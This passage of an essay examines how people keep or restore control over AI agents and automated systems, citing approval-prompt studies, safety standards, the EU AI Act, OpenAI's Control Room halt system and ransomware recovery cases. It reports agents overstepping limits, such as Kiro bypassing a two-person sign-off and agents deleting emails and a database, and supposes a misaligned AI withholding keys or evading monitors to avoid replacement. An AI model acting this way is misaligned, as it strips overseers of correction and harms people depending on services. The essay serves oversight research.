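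Anthropic tested the approval prompt with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

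Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own code, and they might have read more carefully if they had something to lose. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 working developers who use coding agents, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61 percent. It was 70 percent among people who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43 percent among those who didn't.

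Approval prompts are often poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

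Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of careless review than it seems. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and people can judge them without working out what a command does. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who inspect a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code are less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without scrutiny.

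In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) argues that a one-word approval can be genuine if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them, but is a rubber stamp if nobody could find out the reasons. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn toolmakers that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference.

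The case for human checkpoints is stronger if the AI may be misaligned. If the classifier had the same flaw as the agent, its 89 percent catch rate could fall to almost nothing, but the flaw would not affect the testers' rate. A reviewer who catches only 5 percent of dangerous commands still has a 92 percent chance of catching at least one of 50, if the catches are independent. This helps if the AI has to misbehave many times, but not if it needs only one command.

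### Controls between delegation and shutdown

Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 695 publicly reported incidents with AI agents and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They conclude that users can easily hand over authority but have almost no way to limit it afterwards. When a design tool from the software company Figma kept reproducing Apple's weather app, Figma switched off the whole feature. When an agent was deleting emails, a director at Meta could not stop it with commands sent from a phone and had to get to a computer to end the program. By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. Incidents like these end up in incident databases because they are striking, so they don't show how common the problem is.

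An approval step can also fail while it is still in place. Amazon normally required two people to sign off on changes to live systems. An agent called Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

Useful controls between full delegation and shutdown might include a spending cap, a delay before any irreversible action, or a requirement that the agent ask for approval only at certain points. Developers seem to want approval requests of this kind. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to do so when its instructions were ambiguous. People would then see fewer prompts, and those prompts would be more worth reading.

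People need more than an approval button if they want to take the work back completely. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, call this broader ability "takeoverability". A system has it if a new, authorised person can find out which version is in force, get the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents, restore service and assume the responsibilities that go with it. Wang and Liu have in mind a handover between people, such as when the founder of a one-person company that runs on agents leaves, but the same list is a good guide to taking over from an AI. They suggest measuring how long a takeover takes, which an owner could do by timing a colleague who has never run the system.

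Of the five conditions of operability, takeoverability covers legibility, actuation and permission well, but not pace. Wang and Liu treat pace separately, as a "verification queue" that forms when agents produce changes faster than people can check them. They expect a growing queue to push people towards summaries and quick approvals. Their paper proposes this theory without testing it, but the silent approvals that He and colleagues counted fit it well.

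### Putting a checkpoint back

Restoring human approval steps in software is easy. A Claude Code user can change modes with a keystroke, and an administrator can turn off the automatic mode for a whole organisation. An insurer could change one rule to send every claim to the exceptions queue, but somebody would then have to work through those claims.

Suppose a firm's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs 3 minutes to check each one, which adds up to 500 hours of work. If a reviewer can concentrate for 5 hours a day, the firm needs 100 reviewers at work every day, or about 160 on the payroll to cover weekends and holidays. At $60,000 each, they would cost nearly $10 million a year. If the firm has kept only ten people for exceptions, they can check 1,000 decisions a day, and after a month 270,000 customers are waiting. If a reviewer has to obtain payslips, as the Australian officers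 sometimes did, 30 minutes per decision would be more realistic, and the firm would need 1,000 reviewers at work every day.

A firm can restore part of the checkpoint without reviewing every decision. Ten reviewers could check a random 1,000 decisions a day. If one decision in 1,000 is harmful, they will see about one a day, and even if they recognise only one in seven, they will find the first in about a week. The firm then knows that something is wrong, but the harmful decisions outside the sample have already taken effect. The reviewers could instead check the 1,000 decisions with the highest stakes each day. The suspect AI must not choose these, so the firm needs a fixed rule, such as reviewing every payment above a certain amount.

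Some organisations could also process fewer cases. Robodebt grew to 20,000 cases a week only because officers no longer examined them, and a government can claim debts more slowly without hurting anyone. In November 2019 the department stopped using averaging as the only proof of a debt just by telling its staff. Wages and medical claims can't be delayed like this, so a bank or a health insurer would need either the reviewers or another program it trusts.

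Hiring 160 people is a modest task compared with rebuilding a storage grid, though it would be much harder if every insurer had to do it in the same month. Staff who already handle an exceptions queue help because they can train others. If each trained reviewer can train three more in a month, a team of ten can grow to 160 in two months. A firm that has kept no reviewers must first work out how a person would decide a case.

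## What safety standards require: stopping, overriding or operating by hand

Safety rules prescribe many of the controls that a robot or a reactor must have, so its owner has less choice than an insurer, which can decide for itself whether to keep human reviewers. Rules that required owners to keep the means of operating by hand would counteract the loss of manual operation, but most require only a means of stopping the machine.

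### Emergency stop, manual override and degraded mode

Suppose a robot arm lifts 15-kilogram castings from a conveyor into a machine tool. Its emergency stop, a button beside the safety fence, halts the arm, and nobody loads castings after that. A manual override lets a person overrule the program while the machine keeps working, for example to steer the arm around a crooked casting. A degraded mode is planned operation at reduced speed, scope or quality after a fault. If a sensor fails, the arm might continue at a quarter of its usual speed, with or without a person's help.

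Only the override puts a person in charge of the work, and it may depend on the same software that it overrides.

The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce hazards to people, the machine or the work in progress. It must be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but without hindering measures such as the release of trapped people. The machine stays stopped until someone deliberately resets the button, and the reset must not restart it. According to the sensor maker Leuze, the button must be red on a yellow background so that people recognise it without thinking.

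ISO also requires a design that lets a person decide whether to press an emergency stop button without having to consider the consequences. This is right when a colleague's sleeve is caught in the machine. But a designer can meet the requirement only if stopping the machine does no serious harm, and the standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

### Three ways to stop a robot arm

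IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. On the robot arm they work like this:

| Category | What happens to the arm | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and the brakes clamp the joints | Off |
| 1 | The controller slows the arm to a standstill, then the power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The controller slows the arm to a standstill and holds it there | On |

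An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. Category 1 is often gentler, because suddenly cutting the power can jolt the arm off its path or shake a casting loose. Category 2 suits ordinary pauses, such as waiting for the next casting.

The stop categories differ in how much people must rely on the controller, which would matter if it ran an AI they no longer trusted. A category 0 stop does not depend on the controller. In a category 1 stop the controller does the braking, so engineers commonly add a separate timer that cuts the power after a set delay, even if the controller has not braked. If the delay is one second and the controller fails to brake, an arm moving at 2 metres a second travels another 2 metres before it loses power.

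### When stopping is dangerous

A fail-safe design goes into a safe state when something breaks. For the robot arm, the safe state is standing still. Springs press the brakes onto the joints unless electricity holds them off, so a power cut stops the arm. A fail-operational design keeps working after a failure, perhaps in a degraded mode, because stopping would be dangerous. An airliner has to keep flying until it reaches a runway, so its designers give it several computers, power supplies and hydraulic systems.

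Hospitals have equipment of both types. Staff can switch off a faulty X-ray machine and send the patient to another one, but a patient who can't breathe unaided will die within minutes if the ventilator stops. Staff therefore keep a bag nearby that they can squeeze to push air into the patient's lungs. This works very well as a manual fallback for one patient. But if one software fault disabled 30 ventilators, the hospital would need 30 people squeezing bags around the clock, or 90 eight-hour shifts a day. Spare ventilators that run on different software would be a better fallback.

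Whether a stop is safe also depends on how many machines stop together. One bakery can switch off its ovens without hurting anyone, but if every bakery and food factory in a country did so for a month, people would go hungry, even though each oven would be in its safe state. Machinery standards cover the dangers that a machine or production line poses to people near it, but not the harm to customers who depend on its output. Those customers are the ones who would suffer if people could not take work back from an AI.

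### Rules for robots and other machinery

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, came out in a new edition in 2025 and covers moving the arm by hand as well as stopping it. In manual mode, a worker steers the arm from a portable control unit, normally at no more than 250 millimetres a second, while holding a switch in its middle position. The arm stops if the worker lets go of the switch or clenches it in fright. People use this mode mainly to teach the robot new positions and to recover from faults. The standard also requires a way to move the arm without motor power, so that colleagues can free somebody it has trapped.

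A worker could load a few castings this way, but a 3-metre movement takes 12 seconds at manual speed, plus time to aim, compared with 1.5 seconds at 2 metres a second. The control unit also works through the robot's own controller. Opening the fence and lifting the castings without the robot would be quicker, but ISO 10218 does not require the owner to leave room for that.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace the older Machinery Directive in January 2027, requires an emergency stop on most machines. If a machine has several operating modes, the one a person selects must override all others except the emergency stop. However, the manufacturer doesn't have to provide a manual mode.

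The regulation also has new provisions for machines that learn. These machines must keep to their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time to keep them safe. Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless tractors, may need a function that lets a supervisor watch them remotely. The regulation limits the supervisor's remote commands to stopping the machine, starting it and moving it to a safe position. This limit is reasonable, since someone far away may not see a child behind the tractor, but it means the supervisor can't use this function to plough a field.

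### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further than the machinery rules because it covers overriding as well as stopping. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and interpret its output. They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

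In a bank whose AI decides 10,000 loan applications a day, a loan officer could therefore overturn any one decision or stop the whole system. The bank must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't have to employ enough of them to decide the applications by hand once the AI is off. Article 15, on robustness, mentions backup plans only as an optional part of a provider's technical safeguards.

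These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and running critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

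One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Manufacturers therefore still have no official standard for what counts as adequate human oversight. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that they mainly buy time.

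### Manual controls in nuclear plants

American nuclear policy contains the most carefully reasoned requirement for manual controls. A reactor's protection system has several redundant divisions, so that if one fails, the others can still shut the reactor down. If there are four divisions, and each fails independently in one emergency in 1,000, all four will fail together in one emergency in a trillion. But if they run identical software, and a hidden defect in it disables all four in one emergency in 100,000, that defect accounts for practically all the risk of their failing together.

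The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this a common-cause failure. Its guidance for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), explains that all but the simplest digital systems are too complex to test fully, and that nobody can know all the ways they might fail. Traditional design analysis also cannot predict how likely such a failure is. The NRC therefore has applicants assume that such a failure happens and show that the plant could cope or that the risk is insignificant.

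The current version of the policy, set out in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), also requires the main control room to have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and unlikely to fail with it. Operators must be able to use them for "manual, system-level actuation" of critical safety functions, which means starting a whole function, such as emergency cooling, instead of working each valve separately. For today's reactors, these functions include controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, and sealing the containment building.

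A reactor needs more than an emergency stop, because it stays dangerous after it has shut down. At first the fuel still gives off 6 or 7 percent of its full heat, or about 200 megawatts in a reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts. The plant has to keep cooling the core for days.

When a plant relies on a manual action as its backup, NRC reviewers check four of the five conditions of operability. They don't check permission, presumably because the operators on duty already have it. The equipment must be accessible during the emergency, and operators need the right instruments. The manual controls should connect downstream of anything the failure can affect, so that commands reach the pumps and valves. A human-factors evaluation must show that people can perform the action reliably and in time.

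The requirement has a weakness if the threat is a misaligned AI, because it doesn't always call for hardwired manual controls. In 1993 the NRC's staff wanted these controls to be hardwired, but the commissioners reduced this to general guidance applied case by case. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"* (2022) still lists manual backups "not dependent on software" as an important principle for starting a shutdown and other safeguards. Controls that run on different software are probably good enough against a hidden defect, but an AI that can break into other computers might reach them too. Ordinary switches and wires would be much safer in that case.

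The required controls cover the critical safety functions, which do not include generating electricity. Operators can use them to keep the reactor safe, but the city it supplies may still lose power.

### Reactors that need no operator for safety

Part 53, the NRC's optional set of licensing rules for new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a new class of plant, the "self-reliant-mitigation facility", whose design meets the safety criteria without relying on anyone to act in an accident. Such a plant can use operators with a general licence instead of individually licensed ones. Part 53 also allows smaller staffs and remote operation, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*.

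The policy on manual controls applies to every licensing route, but an applicant may propose a different approach if the plant is equally safe. The designer of a small reactor cooled by natural circulation would have a good case for leaving out some of the manual controls. This kind of cooling works because warm water rises, which does not depend on software, so it may protect the public from faulty software better than a control panel would.

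The NRC requires manual controls because people may have to make the reactor safe, so the case for requiring them weakens once a reactor can do that by itself. But people may also need manual controls to keep the plant generating. If one AI ran 20 such reactors remotely and its owner stopped trusting it, the reactors could sit safely idle while their customers had no power.

### OpenAI's Control Room

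AI developers have started to build their own emergency stops. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's precautions from training to release, including isolated test environments and monitoring. The same month, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the jobs in which the company's research models produce output and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

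*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains how Control Room works. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system briefly stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. The agent that deleted a company's production database and backups took only about nine seconds, so Control Room can limit the damage an agent does but can't always prevent it.

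The design is fail-safe. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. A misaligned model would therefore gain nothing by disabling it.

This design works well for research because researchers can delay a training run. If a hospital group relied on a model with the same design to schedule its operating theatres, the schedule would break down whenever the halt system did. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking customer-facing models offline. After such a halt, customers would have to find another person or system to do the work.

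In August 2026, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on Congressman Ted Lieu's website, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Officials will hesitate to use a kill switch on a model that hospitals can't do without. Even if halting the model takes only one command, the decision would be easier if customers had practised a fallback.

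### Ships and airliners

Some transport rules preserve people's ability to take over from automatic systems. SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, allows ships to run with nobody in the engine room, but the crew must still be able to control all machinery essential for the ship's safe operation from beside it, even if the automatic or remote controls fail. Crews must also practise emergency steering at least once every three months. Rules for airliners in the United States and Europe require that each pilot be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly, normally with a button on the control wheel.

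Some safety rules do protect operation by hand. The ship rule goes further than the nuclear one because it lets people keep the ship sailing as well as make it safe. But most of the rules for factory machines protect people from the machine, as do the proposed US brake rules for driverless cars and Britain's guidance for driverless metros. Article 14 also gives people the power to overrule the AI, but it doesn't require that they be able to work without it.

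Ships and airliners are exceptions largely because stopping can endanger the people on board and because a crew is there to take over. Both reasons apply less to a cargo ship with no crew, just as there is less reason to require a control panel for a reactor that cools itself. Safety rules are therefore likely to require less manual control as automation improves.

Laws on essential services aim instead to keep the service running for customers. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, for example, requires operators of such services to plan for business continuity, including backups and disaster recovery. An operator can meet this requirement with a second computer system, even if it runs the same AI.

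Regulators could combine this concern for customers with the NRC's reasoning. They would name the few services that must continue, assume that every copy of the AI fails at once, and require the operator to show that people or an independent system could provide a minimum level of each service. For example, a water utility might have to keep a third of its normal supply flowing for a month using switches beside the pumps, and let an inspector time the staff while they practise.

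## Organizations that went back to manual work when their IT failed

Few organisations practise working without their computers for a month, but ransomware attacks have forced some large ones to do it. In these attacks, intruders encrypt an organisation's files and demand money for the key. The victims usually switch off many systems that still work, because they can't tell which ones the intruders control. These attacks are better evidence about misaligned AI than an ordinary breakdown, such as the failed circuit board that stopped Vancouver's trains, because the victims face a hostile intruder and give up working automation they no longer trust.

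Reversion means returning to manual work after automation fails or its owner withdraws it. It is measured by the share of normal output that people achieve by hand, how long they can keep this up, and the backlog they leave.

| Organisation | What failed | What people used instead | Output | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro, aluminium, 2019 | Company-wide IT | Machine controls, printouts, retired staff | About 50% in the extrusion division after three days, near normal elsewhere | Six to eight weeks largely without IT | About NOK 800 million |
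| Ireland's health service, 2021 | National health IT | Paper, fax, analogue phones | Many services slower, some closed | 130 days to restore 99% of applications | €51 million in 2021 |
| Synnovis, London pathology, 2024 | Almost all laboratory IT | Manual handling of urgent tests, other laboratories | 67% of capacity after eight weeks | Over three months for GPs' blood tests | 11,862 postponed appointments and procedures |
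| Jaguar Land Rover, cars, 2025 | Global IT | Nothing that could keep the UK plants running | No cars from the UK plants | Five weeks | £1.9 billion across the UK economy |
| Asahi, drinks, 2025 | Ordering and shipping systems | Visits, phone, fax | Soft-drinks revenue at 60% of the previous year's in October, about 75% in November | Nine weeks | About 40% of October's soft-drinks revenue |

The costs are not comparable. Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* gives the company's own estimate of its total cost. The Irish figure consists of €37 million in running costs and €14 million in capital spending. It leaves out the independently run voluntary hospitals and the staff time spent keeping paper records and typing them up afterwards, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) by the Comptroller and Auditor General, Ireland's state auditor. Hallam (2025) reported in *Jaguar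 cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* that the Jaguar Land Rover estimate covers more than 5,000 affected organisations.

### Norsk Hydro's missing buttons

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company, had about 170 plants when ransomware hit it on 19 March 2019. It shut down its network and refused to pay. The entire workforce used pen and paper in the first days, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019). Microsoft, which published this account, helped with the recovery.

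The Norwegian smelters ran normally on the first day, but with more manual work. Several extrusion and rolling plants stopped because they couldn't connect to their production systems, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update Hydro subject to cyber attack*. On 22 March, the extrusion division, which presses heated aluminium into shapes such as window frames, was at about half its normal output (Norsk Hydro, 2019). Four days later, Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) put three of the division's units at 70 to 80 percent, but a fourth, Building Systems, was still almost at a standstill.

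During the later recovery, Building Systems rose from 20 percent of normal output to between 40 and 50 percent in a single day, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019). That jump looks more like the result of a computer system being restored than of staff working faster, so the earliest figures are the best guide to what people could do by hand.

Most of the factories could keep going at first because their machinery was not directly connected to the group's IT platform. But they had lost their customer lists and order books, so they soon ran out of work they knew how to do. Staff searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer data. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, the plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium was the exception. Its sales manager distrusted the IT system and printed out all the orders every Monday,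 so the plant worked more or less as usual.

Other plants had machines that nobody on the current staff had ever run by hand, and retired workers came back to offer their expertise. Halvor Molland, the company's head of communications, told the regulator's journal that "a few too many buttons are removed." Molland did not credit pensioners with saving the company, as headlines had, but concluded that it made sense to put some manual controls back on the machines.

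This is unusually direct support for premise 3 of the ratchet argument, since the company is describing its own factories. It also counts a little against premise 4, because Norsk Hydro came to think that at least some of the missing controls were worth paying for, though only after it had lost a lot of money.

Its hydropower stations were unaffected by the attack. Norwegian emergency rules require power producers to keep the stations' systems separate from the rest of the company's IT. A rule like this would also help against a misaligned AI, because an AI that runs the offices would have no direct route to the turbines.

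### Irish hospitals on paper

On 14 May 2021, Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services, switched off its whole network, including systems the ransomware had not affected, to contain an attack. Staff turned to pen and paper, fax, and mobile and analogue phones, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned.

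Staff could do only some tasks on paper. Radiology departments could still take X-rays, but doctors couldn't see a patient's earlier images or send new ones to another hospital. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and the HSE arranged for urgent patients to go to private hospitals. The Stack reported that 31 of 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services. Hospitals were also cancelling appointments due to Covid-19, so nobody can say exactly how much care patients missed because of the attack.

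The services that coped best were those that still relied on paper records, according to The Irish Times' *Opening of email attachment led to HSE cyber attack, report finds*. In Romania, the authorities told more than 100 hospitals to disconnect from the internet during an attack in February 2024. Tidy (2026) reported for the BBC, in *How 100 hospitals switched to pen and paper*, that some of the doctors said going back to paper was easier because the country had moved to digital systems fairly recently. If they are right, these cases make reversion look easier than it will be for organisations whose staff have only ever worked with digital systems.

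The HSE was also very lucky. Six days after the attack, the criminals posted a link to the decryption key. Even with the key, the HSE needed until 21 September to restore 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. PwC considers it highly likely that recovery would have taken much longer without the key, and that some data would have been lost for good. It also points out that the attackers used fairly simple methods and did not target medical devices. An AI trying to avoid replacement might withhold the key, use more sophisticated methods and attack medical devices.

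Part of the delay was avoidable. The HSE had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its teams couldn't start with the most important ones.

### Blood tests in south-east London

Synnovis analyses blood and tissue samples for hospitals and GPs in south-east London. After ransomware disabled almost all its IT on 3 June 2024, it told GPs that it could process only 400 blood samples a day from the affected hospital trusts, and only if a clinician judged them critical. It couldn't track unprocessed samples, according to the BBC's *Blood test delays continue after cyber attack*.

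Laboratory capacity was back to 67 percent of normal by 1 August, according to NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024), and other laboratories were helping with GPs' tests. But the two most affected trusts were still postponing nearly as many outpatient appointments as before. They postponed 1,074 in the eighth week, compared with 8,349 in the first seven weeks, or about 1,200 a week, according to NHS England.

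The workarounds also used up supplies that other hospitals needed. Without the systems for matching blood to patients, doctors relied more on type O, which suits most people. BTW Media, citing figures from the blood service, reported that the affected hospitals' use of O negative rose by 94 percent and contributed to a national shortage. By the end, the two trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures. Digital Health's *GP blood testing restored three months after Synnovis cyber attack* (2024) reported that GPs had their normal blood testing back in September, but transfusion services needed a few more weeks.

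### A brewer with a fax machine and a carmaker without cars

The attack on the Japanese drinks company Asahi in September 2025 disabled the system that handled all its orders and shipments. Staff took orders in person, by phone and by fax. More than a month later, shipments were at 10 percent of normal, a spokesperson said, according to Insurance Journal. But Best (2025) reported in *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* that the soft-drinks division's October revenue was about 60 percent of the previous year's. The revenue figure covers a month rather than one point in time, though only for one division, and is probably the better guide to how much customers bought.

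Just Food (2025) reports that the division reached about 75 percent in November, while staff were still handling orders and shipping by hand. Asahi had been widening the range of products it shipped, and staff had presumably also got better at the work. This is the best sign in the five cases that manual output can grow without the old system. Electronic ordering returned on 2 and 3 December.

Jaguar Land Rover switched off its systems after a cyber attack and built no cars at its British factories for five weeks from 1 September 2025, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* (2025). The company told production workers at its Halewood plant to stay at home, City AM's *Jaguar Land Rover hit by cyber attack forcing production shutdown* reported. The factories normally make around 1,000 cars a day, so they lost about 25,000 cars of production, assuming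 a five-day week.

The company's obstacle was probably a lack of information. It had the people and tools, because workers still do much of the final assembly of a car by hand. A faxed drinks order needs little more than a product, a quantity and an address, but a car may need a particular wiring harness, seat and dashboard, and each has to reach the line at the same time as the car's body.

If 200 parts on each car depended on what the buyer ordered, staff would have to match 200,000 parts to cars every day. At a minute each, this would take about 420 people working eight-hour shifts, and a large carmaker could find that many. But both the staff and the suppliers would need a list of the parts for each car. If the only copy were in a system that the company had switched off, the extra staff could not match the parts.

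Lichtervelde's ring binder met the same need at a plant with simpler products. A printout is a very cheap way to keep a system's information readable when the computers fail, but it goes out of date quickly. An aluminium plant can still use a week-old list of orders, whereas a storage grid's list of bin positions would be wrong within minutes of the robots restarting.

Returning to manual work also depends on customers. Asahi's fax machines were useful only because bars and shops were willing to order by fax. A customer whose purchasing software accepts only electronic confirmations might have to buy from another supplier. As more firms automate their ordering, a supplier may keep its phones and paper forms but have no customers who can use them.

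### How long the backlog lasts

Work that people can't do during an outage may still be waiting when the system returns. Suppose manual work covers a share *f* of demand for *T* days. Each day leaves 1 − *f* of a day's work undone, so the backlog at the end is *T*(1 − *f*) days' work. If the restored system can handle normal demand plus a spare share *s*, it clears *s* of a day's work from the backlog each day. The time to clear it is therefore

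*T*(1 − *f*) / *s* days.

If staff working by hand meet 40 percent of demand during a 10-day outage, they leave a backlog of 6 days' work. With 10 percent spare capacity, the restored system takes 60 days to clear it, six times as long as the outage.

Spare capacity matters at least as much as skill at manual work. If people covered 70 percent of demand instead of 40, the backlog would last 30 days. Doubling the spare capacity to 20 percent would have the same effect. A hospital that normally has only 2 percent spare capacity would need 300 days. Automation that lets a company run with less spare capacity therefore makes outages more damaging, even if the company keeps all its manual controls.

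The formula leaves out the work of entering paper records into the restored system, which took the HSE considerable effort. If entering a record takes a fraction *r* of the work of handling a case normally, the time becomes *T*(1 − *f* + *rf*)/*s*. With *r* at 0.2, the 60 days in the example become 68. Some Irish records were never recovered, and the HSE expected the gaps to affect clinical practice for some time.

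A large attack in 2026 caused a backlog of orders at the American medical-device maker Boston Scientific, which lost access to many of its systems on 25 August. Five days later it could still take orders electronically but was queuing them because it couldn't ship them, according to Boston Scientific's *Archived update on cybersecurity incident* (2026). Meanwhile, workers at its Irish plants had been sent home or told not to come in, according to DysruptionHub's *Boston Scientific cyber incident disrupts global operations* (2026).

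By 8 September, Boston Scientific's main distribution centres were shipping at or above normal levels, according to *Boston Scientific Reports Material Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Operations* (2026), Earnings Feed's summary of the company's filing. If the centres had shipped nothing for ten days and could then ship 20 percent more than usual, they would have needed 50 days to catch up.

However, some customers do not wait for service to resume. Mahatole (2026) reported in *Boston Scientific Says Unlikely to Meet 2026 Forecast After Cyberattack Disruption* that the company expected to recover only a portion of the lost revenue. A surgeon can often use another company's device, and a passenger in a stalled robotaxi finds another way home. A brewer probably never recovers most of its missed sales, which hurts its profits but leaves no backlog. The formula fits hospitals best, because a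 patient who needs an operation in June usually still needs it in September.

Stryker, another American device maker, fared better. An attack in early 2026 shut down its ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks and cut into its first-quarter results, according to Healthcare Dive. But MassDevice (2026) reported that the company was fully operational by 9 April and did not expect a material effect on its forecast for the year. A company can evidently stop for weeks without much lasting damage if its customers can wait and it has enough capacity to catch up.

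### Withdrawing an AI for good

All five outages were temporary, and each organisation got back its old system or one close to it. Staff could put up with long hours because they expected the outage to end. Norsk Hydro's recovery teams, for example, worked around the clock, a pace they could not have kept up for a year.

If an organisation withdraws an AI permanently and has no substitute, the backlog never shrinks. When people can cover only 40 percent of demand, every 100 days add 60 days' work to the backlog. The organisation then has to hire more people, turn customers away or find other software. How quickly manual output can grow therefore matters most. Asahi's rise from 60 to 75 percent in a month is encouraging, but the last 25 percent may be much harder to reach than the first.

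A permanent withdrawal also has advantages over a ransomware attack. The organisation can often choose the date, print what it needs beforehand and train people. It may keep its databases, email and ordinary programs. The HSE lost all of these at once. A hospital that removed only an AI scheduler would still have them, so it could probably do much better with a spreadsheet than the Irish hospitals did with paper.

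How much a shortage of buttons for manual control matters depends on how much else the AI controls. Norsk Hydro's machines mostly kept their own automation because they were separate from the office network. If one AI had run both, the company would have lost the machines' automatic control along with the order books, and the shortage of buttons would have mattered far more. The company could also rebuild its servers from backups. A firm that designed its work around an AI from the beginning might have nothing to restore except copies of the AI it no longer trusts.

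Outside help could also be scarce if the organizations providing it relied on the same suspect AI, because they would all need help at the same time. Synnovis could turn to other laboratories, and the HSE could turn to private hospitals. The five cases provide no evidence about what happens when a failure affects the helpers too.

The evidence is also selective. Large companies that survive have the resources to publish what they learned, but some companies don't survive. KNP, a British haulage group, collapsed in 2023, a few months after a ransomware attack, and about 700 people lost their jobs. Easy successes are also underreported, because an office that works from paper for a morning and then carries on doesn't make the news. The five cases are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong and what helps, but they can't show how often going back to manual work succeeds.

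Government agencies have started advising organizations to prepare for manual work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies in October 2025 to plan how they would operate without their IT, and to keep those plans on paper or otherwise offline. The American cybersecurity agency CISA also recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan for responding to an attack. Torstein Gimnes Are, who was head of information security at Norsk Hydro during the attack, recommends keeping backups separate from the regular IT platform and having enough information on paper to keep working.

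For a company that relies on AI, such a plan would need a recent list of orders, stored where the AI can't alter it, the phone numbers of suppliers and customers, and a list of which services to restore first. It should also name the machines that people can run without the AI and the employees who know how. The company then has to test the plan, including by running those machines by hand, because Norsk Hydro had practised for a cyberattack and still found machines that none of its staff had run that way.

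## Cash as a second payment system kept for emergencies

Cash is a parallel system, a separate, manual way of doing a job that automation normally does. Such a system survives only while enough people use it in ordinary times. A company can keep a printed order list or an old control panel by itself, but a shop cannot keep cash going alone because notes are useful only if customers carry them, banks supply them and other shops accept them. Maintenance can keep a metro train's driving desk working through years of disuse, but it would not do the same for cash.

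### What cash needs

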